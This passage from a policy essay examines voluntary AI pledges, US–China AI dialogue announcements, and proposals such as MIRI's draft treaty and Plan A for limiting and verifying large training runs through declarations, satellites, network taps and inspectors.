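Nine weeks after the signing, the accord had produced a timetable. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Until the standards exist, an auditor can usefully report whether a company does what it says it does, but not whether that is enough.

The timetable does make failure easy to see, because on 1 January journalists can ask six companies who their auditors are. The risk of embarrassment should push the companies to hire auditors, but it does much less to make them hire strict ones. A government that had announced a compute limit would feel the same pressure to finish a deal even if its checks were weak. The accord offers an early and fairly low-stakes chance to see how that pressure works.

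Companies that choose their own auditors can also shop around for a clean report. Suppose an auditor has an 80% chance of finding a serious fault, so a company with such a fault has a 20% chance of getting a clean report from one auditor. If the company quietly tries three auditors who judge independently, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would presumably gain from rules about who may provide them, but the question is a good one. Arms-control treaties seldom have this problem, because the inspected country does not normally hire the inspectors.

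Other parts of the government may supply some of the missing enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony and documents. The FTC has long treated broken public promises, such as those in privacy policies, as deception. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord and then ignored it could conceivably face a deception case, though the accord's loose wording would be hard to enforce.

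In October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report would be due around the beginning of February, just after the companies' own deadline for minimum standards. Baker Botts says the group is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account.

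The accord was the administration's second voluntary scheme of the year. In June Trump had ordered a framework under which the government would review advanced models before release if their developers agreed. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework*. If it remained unpublished, companies that had not been briefed might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms, and the public could not tell whether it was strict.

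### Human control of nuclear weapons

President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China made the first notable AI promise between their governments when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to both governments' accounts of the meeting, they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections or exchange of data, and did not say how either country would show that it was complying.

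The promise required little change from either government. The United States had declared a similar policy in 2022, and neither leader is likely to have wanted to hand the decision to a machine. Checking the promise would be extremely difficult, because an inspector would need to know how software feeds into a nuclear command system and how long an officer has to question its advice, and no government would show that to a rival. The statement fits the pattern in which governments promise what they meant to do anyway and do not ask for proof.

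An earlier promise of talks had also led to little. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to begin government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

Trump and Xi announced a new dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents after their summit in Washington in September 2026. Each government published its own account. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American account, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) quotes the Chinese one.

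| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

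The only real difference between the two texts is the name. The Chinese ministry's remark about wording, as reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, neither confirms nor denies that Xi agreed to Trump's term. The texts agree much more closely than the American and Iranian accounts of the 2015 framework did, but mainly because they contain so little. Neither commits its government to limit anything or to admit inspectors.

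They also omit details the channel would need to work. The American text does not define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an incident might mean a stolen model, a computer intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

Even a well-defined channel would need evidence behind it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times also quotes, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. He thinks a hotline could help, but says it is unclear how the other government would show that it had not ordered an attack. Since an official could lie over the telephone, a convincing denial would require records of what the agents were told to do, and a way for the other side to tell that nobody had altered them. Officials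 would need much the same methods to prove what a data centre had been calculating, so a channel that dealt seriously with incidents could be useful practice for verifying a limit.

American officials ruled out more ambitious uses almost immediately. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, since America was ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He was speaking about cooperation in general, not inspectors, but a president who later wanted to admit Chinese experts to a data centre would have to explain those words.

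### What the November meeting produced

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, mainly hoped the governments would use the November exchange to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and to discuss keeping human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is less clear whether the new dialogue met. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the leaders' own talks, not a session of officials under the dialogue's name. It gives a firm date, 13 November, for the first meeting of the Board of Trade, which the two governments had also announced that year, and mentions plans for an agricultural working group to follow. The leaders can evidently turn an announcement into a working body when the subject is farm goods. George Chen, a consultant quoted in the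 article, says agricultural trade is relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chips.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the summit, but said the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI. American officials claimed more, and Bessent announced the agreement on human involvement in military decisions the day after the meeting. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it.

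The lack of a text matters because Bessent gave two versions in one interview, which The Straits Times quotes. One was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which would require a person to take part whenever a drone's software chose a target. The other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a general to order an offensive and leave every target to the software. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The 2024 promise was narrower, but both governments had put it in writing.

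Trump added a third result at a press briefing on 20 November, saying that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. Until then, Trump had argued that regulation would help China catch up. He was also under pressure at home over technology outages and new data centres, so the remark may have served partly to reassure people, in the way Edelman described.

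This is the closest thing so far to an announced AI limit with no verification, but it is still far from being one. Trump gave no number or date, so he could present almost any joint document as the promised guardrails. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would give him an early chance to do so. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before Shenzhen that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

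Meanwhile, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent defended the restrictions after the summit and saw no conflict with the agreement on military AI. For a rival judging American intentions, new export rules are probably better evidence than a remark about guardrails, because they cost American companies sales.

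### Scoring, legislation and withdrawal

| Pledge | Checking when announced | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause (2023) | Company judged itself | Withdrawn |
| White House commitments (2023) | None | Outside scoring; federal reporting rule introduced, then revoked |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies judged themselves | Outside scoring; Californian law |
| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | None | No agreed checks; broader spoken promise in 2026 |
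| Embedded evaluators (2026) | Evaluators promised | Too recent to judge |
| White House accord (2026) | Auditors promised but not named | Deadlines for auditors and standards |
| US–China dialogue and channel (2026) | None | Leaders' talks; no public definition of an incident |

The most reliable effect of making the pledges public was that outsiders scored them. Researchers could score the 2023 and 2024 pledges without the companies' permission because the companies had published them. But a poor score carries no penalty beyond embarrassment, and governments can ignore it as easily as companies can.

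Binding checks came twice, through an order from President Biden and a California law. Biden had planned his order before the companies' announcement, so the pledges deserve more credit for the California law. Legislators might have regulated AI anyway, since many people were worried about it, but the law requires a kind of document that companies had already been writing voluntarily. The pledges gave legislators a tested model to copy, much as the joint experiment of 1988 did for the test-ban negotiators.

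Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, the clearest promise of restraint, while most commitments to publish documents have survived or become law. One company's decision is weak evidence, but it is what the prisoner's dilemma predicts. If its competitors do not follow, a company loses little by publishing a report but could lose its place in the market by stopping a training run.

The leaders of the two governments met again and made a new promise on a similar subject, also with no way to verify it. They neither abandoned nor strengthened their earlier promises. A government can keep making such promises for years without breaking its word, and each announcement makes news.

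### From companies to rival states

American AI companies make their pledges under a government that can turn those pledges into law, demand documents and fine a company for lying. Their employees can talk to reporters, and their investors can sue. China and the United States have no such authority above them, so the path from the Seoul commitments to the Californian law is weak evidence of how an unverified treaty between the two countries would develop. The pledges also don't show how much access a government would give a rival's inspectors, since an auditor whom a company hires and can dismiss is a much smaller threat to its secrets than those inspectors would be to a government's.

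The companies' record may be too pessimistic a guide to how an agreement between governments would fare. The outsiders who score company pledges are mostly small groups of researchers reading public documents. A government that suspected its rival of exceeding a compute limit would have satellites and spies, and a strong reason to use them. It could also impose a harsher penalty than a score of 17% by resuming its own training.

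The companies' experience should apply better to problems of wording and competition. Rival governments would argue about what counts as a training run, much as Google and its critics disagreed about what counts as a release, and more would be at stake. A government that had promised to hold back alone would feel the same pressure as Anthropic. The accord also gives a rough idea of how long the easy part takes. Six companies from one country, working with a government that prefers light rules, gave themselves 124 days from the signing to produce minimum standards for their own internal controls. Two rivals negotiating inspections of each other's data centres would probably need much longer.

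## Staged AI agreements and where they place verification

The most detailed plans for a limit on AI training between the United States and China come from small research groups, not governments. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its forecasts, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a fictional account of how the two governments might strike a deal and what would follow. Both plans begin with rough checks and add better ones later. Plan A opens with a president's public appeal, while MIRI's draft does not specify when the agreement would be announced.

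### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. The ban is meant to prevent superintelligence, defined as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. The ceiling is very low, since Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many operations. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because improving algorithms keep making runs of the same size produce more capable models.

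A low ceiling is harder to police because a thousand of the hypothetical chips used earlier could complete a forbidden run in 29 days. The draft therefore requires owners to move any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

An appendix describes six stages by which the two governments might get there. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and give no dates. In the last two stages, the world solves the safety problems and then builds superintelligence. The first four are as follows.

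| Stage | What the public learns | What binds | What the parties can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | A joint declaration by the two leaders on responsible AI | Promises about uses, such as no first AI-driven cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Limited declarations about chips; research on verification begins |
| 2. Transparency | Not specified; the main disclosures are confidential | Advance notice of large training runs | Yearly lists of important AI systems and data centres |
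| 3. Commitments | Not specified | Training limit still under negotiation | Trials of methods for checking how chips are used |
| 4. The agreement | Not specified | Training ban; chips moved to monitored sites | Full monitoring |

The declaration in the first stage contains no limit on training, so the leaders make no promise that depends on unfinished monitoring. But they could reveal the planned ban either when negotiations open in stage three or when the ban takes effect in stage four. If they revealed it in stage three, developers could rush training throughout the negotiations and trials, before the ban took effect.

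Washington and Beijing have already done some of what the first two stages require by issuing statements on human control of weapons and setting up an incident channel. In their published accounts of the AI dialogue, neither government mentions lists of data centres or notice of training runs, the measures that would help with monitoring.

The draft's rules for inspecting suspected sites also have a weakness. A government must grant access within 24 hours, far faster than Iran had to in 2015, and inspectors may make up to 20 such visits a year in each country. But an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, must first approve each visit by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters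 of the council vote to stop it.

### Plan A

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, explains its three steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They then find the existing chips, using sales records and the size of the buildings that house most of them. Finally, they move the chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and thinks the devices for monitoring the data centres would take one to two years to develop.

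*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario, describes its fictional 2029. The American president publicly calls for an end to the race, and China accepts. The public therefore learns of the deal before most of its verification is in place. Large data-centre owners and their suppliers then publish their purchases and sales, and inspectors visit each other's sites. All new training stops, while companies go on serving customers with existing models. Technicians then fit the data centres with devices that can confirm no training is taking place. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI compute, and research restarts under joint rules in 2030.

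Plan A is a staged agreement, but its first stage is unusually demanding because the pause is binding while monitoring still depends largely on public lists and visits. A complete pause is at least simpler to check than a threshold, because any new training is a violation and inspectors don't need to measure its size.

The schedule also assumes that engineers have done much of the work before the president speaks. If they started only after the speech, a development time of one to two years would push installation into 2030 or 2031. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* describes work on equipment that limits a data centre to inference as partly in progress, with more still to do. A government that copied the announcement without this preparation would have a much longer interim period than the story's.

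The two plans also differ on how many hidden chips they can tolerate. Hamamoto's figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents at the time of the deal. Half a per cent of that, 1.4 million, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two days. Hiding that many would be a huge violation under MIRI's draft. Alexander considers a hidden share of 1.5% tolerable for a while, because the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI.

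That calculation depends on algorithms improving slowly. Under Plan A, developers would publish almost all their research, so a secret programme could copy every advance. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers might find a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The authors replied that Plan A includes serious attempts to slow such discoveries. MIRI would go further and ban the research, checking compliance by interviewing scientists and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape notice.

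Spreading a training run over many small sites looks like a less serious problem, at least for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. This is more reassuring under Plan A than under MIRI's draft, because if a leading model takes 10^27 operations, 0.1% of that is 10^24, which is where MIRI's ban begins.

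### What governments could check at once

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware. The simplest starting point is declarations, in which companies would report their chips and officials would compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, said that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that owners could declare.

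Verification by satellite doesn't require anyone's permission. Scher and colleagues say that sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually have large buildings, electrical substations and a visible heat signature. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI already estimates the power and compute of the world's largest AI data centres from satellite images and permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis with the companies' announcements, and found inconsistencies at both.

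A monitor needs equipment inside the data centre to learn what the chips are calculating. The leading candidate is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing along a cable. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper hosted by MIRI, explains how a tap could work without giving a foreign government the data. The tap turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the data. The monitor receives only the hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the traffic. Later the monitor picks some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers. These check the work and release only an answer, such as whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, in a format both sides have agreed on.

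Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the records come from a forbidden training run, and the sealed computers always recognise such a record, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of detecting the run. If only 0.1% of the records come from the run, the chance falls to 26%.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed violations. If a monitor checked a million records a day and faulty equipment caused one honest record in a million to fail, it would raise an average of one false alarm a day. A cheating government could blame its own failed checks on similar faults. The working paper calls for an agreed procedure for investigating each mismatch until the parties agree on its cause. Such a procedure matters even more under MIRI's draft, which permits military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

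The taps may be fairly cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the initial cost of monitoring traffic between a data centre and the outside world at less than 0.01% of the centre's cost. Traffic between the chips inside is much heavier, and Cankaya thinks taps there would probably have to be phased in. Kokotajlo expects the first verification hardware to cost several billion dollars in total and then to add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

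Under chip-level attestation, each chip would sign a statement of which program it is running. This sounds simpler than network taps, but a rival would have to trust that the manufacturer had not built in a way to forge the signature. The working paper considers such trust unlikely between hostile governments, so its design avoids any chip that both sides must trust.

| Method | What it can show | When it could start | What it exposes |
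|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and sales records | Number and owners of chips | At once | National computing capacity, suppliers |
| Satellite and power data | Large sites and their rough capacity | At once | Mostly things already visible |
| Inspectors with access to logs | What staff and machines have been doing | Once the host admits them | Research, customers, staff messages |
| Network taps with sealed checking | What the chips calculated | One to two years, by Plan A's estimate | Very little, if the design works |
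| Chip-level attestation | Which program a chip ran | Probably several years | Very little, but rivals must trust the chip |

### Inspectors in place of unfinished devices

Governments could begin with human inspectors and add verification equipment later. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving inspectors read-only access to a laboratory's internal logs and messages. The inspectors could work beside the staff, ask questions and use AI systems to search the records for anything suspicious. This would require no new hardware, and the laboratory would find it very hard to hide a large training run from inspectors who could read its messages.

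The same access would reveal almost everything the company wants to protect. Inspectors could learn how it trains its models, what it plans to build next, what its customers are asking and which engineers are worth recruiting. In the earlier model, if log access doubled the harm from intrusion (K), the most monitoring an inspected government would allow would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Intrusive inspection could therefore make an early start technically possible but politically harder.

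Plan A's rule on publishing research would reduce this harm. Once developers have published their training methods, an inspector who watches them train has fewer secrets to steal. Customers' conversations and military work would still be private. Governments would also have to publish the research before they knew whether the inspections worked, and they could not take it back.

Inspectors would still be needed with better equipment. The working paper assumes continuous monitoring of the data centre's perimeter, of everyone who enters, and of the cables that connect the taps. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen devices, because someone with enough time alone with a monitoring device could probably defeat it. But better equipment would reduce how much inspectors need to read, and they would learn far less about a company from checking cables than from reading its mail.

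Negotiators could use this difference to speed up work on the taps by agreeing that inspectors will have access to the logs until the taps pass a test, and only to the taps afterwards. The inspected government would then want the taps finished quickly, whereas under an unmonitored pause it might prefer to keep finding faults in them. A government would accept this first stage only if it badly wanted the deal, and its intelligence agencies would object. It might agree if inspectors could at first enter only a few commercial data centres.

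### Building the checks before the deal

Seismologists spent twenty years preparing to monitor a nuclear test ban before governments agreed to one. In 1976, at Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could exchange seismic data. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War took part, and they left diplomats to decide whether to ban tests. They organised three large trials, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995, in which dozens of countries exchanged readings from their stations.

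Much of the technical work was ready when negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in January 1994. The UN General Assembly adopted the text in September 1996. The third trial helped provide the basis for the treaty's seismic network. The twenty years are not a good measure of how long the science needed, because the governments were unwilling to negotiate a ban for much of that time.

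Despite this preparation, the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999, partly because some senators still doubted that it could be verified, and the treaty has never entered into force. Its monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Countries now have good monitoring but no binding limit, roughly the reverse of their situation under the 1974 test-ban treaty.

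The Chemical Weapons Convention was more successful. During the negotiations, governments carried out trial inspections at their own chemical plants and military sites. The trials helped them develop managed access, under which a host can cover sensitive equipment or restrict inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, as long as it still helps the inspectors resolve the question that brought them there. Negotiators of an AI agreement could hold similar trials. For example, British experts could play the foreign inspectors at an American data centre.

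Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. Its terms prevented it from entering into force for at least two years, and it took a little over four. Officials used the time to write procedures and train inspectors, so the obligations and the inspections started almost together in 1997. The delay was tolerable partly because the weapons were old and the stocks would take years to destroy anyway. Even with this preparation, no government used its power to request a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

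Work on AI verification is at a much earlier stage. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers have mostly agreed that a first usable system should contain devices that technicians can add to existing data centres and a separate set of computers for checking. The working paper still calls for critics to attack its design on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. Amodo, a company involved in this work, says in its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

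These efforts would need government backing to become an equivalent of the Group of Scientific Experts. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Testing a network tap would commit neither side to a limit, and each government's engineers could learn what the other side would refuse to show them.

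The argument against waiting is that AI may advance too quickly. If a government waits two years from December 2026 for finished devices, the wait will end in December 2028, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. If his forecast is sound, that government has about an even chance of being too late. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose medians range from 2028 to 2033. With the 2033 median, governments would have more than four years left after the wait.

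Forecasts this far apart justify starting the engineering for verification now, but not a rushed announcement or a long wait. This work doesn't require agreement on the limit, and it shortens the interim period whatever date the leaders choose. Even a half-finished verification system would let them announce a pause backed by more than declarations and visits.

### Tying the announcement to the monitoring

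An agreement could make the limit binding only once monitoring works, but deciding when it works is difficult. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critic complains that Plan A explains how governments would see each other's compute and destroy it, but not how they would settle disagreements. At one point in the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping resolve a dispute over a new training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. The authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, that critics were welcome to propose a better procedure, and that a transparent argument was still better than a secret race.

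The reply is reasonable for problems nobody can foresee, but negotiators can foresee that the monitors might not be ready, and they could publish a minimum standard in advance. A neutral team might arrange ten mock training runs at secret times and places, and the monitors would pass if they detected at least nine within two weeks. A system that detects 95% of such runs would pass about 91% of the time, while one that detects only 60% would pass less than 5% of the time. The team would have to be neutral because a host that wanted to delay the limit could make the runs unusually hard to find.

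A published standard would also make weak checks harder to defend politically, since journalists could compare the result with the promise. But the public might object to strong checks. The same critic of Plan A fears that its taps would let governments read nearly everything people ask AI systems. The critic says the plan would guarantee that companies delete customers' conversations on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without that guarantee. The authors answered that racing ahead, sabotaging China or slowing down only briefly would all be worse for privacy, and that only an indefinite halt could plausibly be less worrying. They added that Plan A would still work with a much larger share of private use. Negotiators would be wise to settle that share before the announcement. Otherwise voters might demand monitoring when the agreement is announced,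 then turn against it when they learn how it works.

Leaders could also announce a pause that expires after eighteen months unless the monitors have passed the test. They could let it lapse without breaking a promise, so they would be under less pressure to approve poor checks. An unverified limit also could not stay in force for decades, as the ban on biological weapons has. However, a government that wanted to resume training would only have to stall until the pause expired.

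An expiry date looks like a mistake for the later, verified agreement. Plan A would rely on "mutually assured compute destruction", with each country building its new data centres where the other could easily destroy them if the deal failed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this is stable only while both countries still believe a fast intelligence explosion is too dangerous, and that presidents and public opinion change. A fixed end date would give every new president an easy way to leave. Kokotajlo adds that a race resumed years later could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, which is why he wants the new data centres destroyed if the deal breaks down. MIRI's draft has no end date, and a country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues concede, however,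 that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Releasing benefits in steps would reward each side for admitting inspectors, as it did with Iran in 2013. The main benefits Plan A offers China are access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Instalments would protect the United States against losing everything before the first inspection, but they would not answer Friedman's objection, because China would still have caught up by the last instalment. Plan A's reply to a different critic says that the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal, which helps explain why China might sign but not why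 the United States would. Access to computing power would be a safer early instalment than algorithms, because the owner of a data centre can switch it off later, while an algorithm cannot be taken back once it is shared.

The parties could also keep their talks private until the whole text is complete. That would give developers less warning and leave negotiators freer to trade one kind of access for another. Secrecy fits the confidential disclosures in MIRI's second stage, but not the opening of Plan A, where it would lose the help of analysts from many countries who examine public lists of chip sales. The chemical weapons negotiators took a middle course and regularly published their draft with the disputed words in square brackets, so outsiders could see which inspection rules were unsettled.

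Kokotajlo doubts that a single signing would matter much. He compares Plan A to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in each government in constant contact. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because much of its progress builds on American work. The public would then hear first of a domestic limit, which American officials could check by demanding records and fining companies that lied. The United States would have less restraint left to offer in exchange for access to Chinese data centres, as with biological weapons after 1969, although it could still threaten to repeal the law. It would also have a regulator, a list of its own chips and some practice at inspecting them before it negotiated with anyone.
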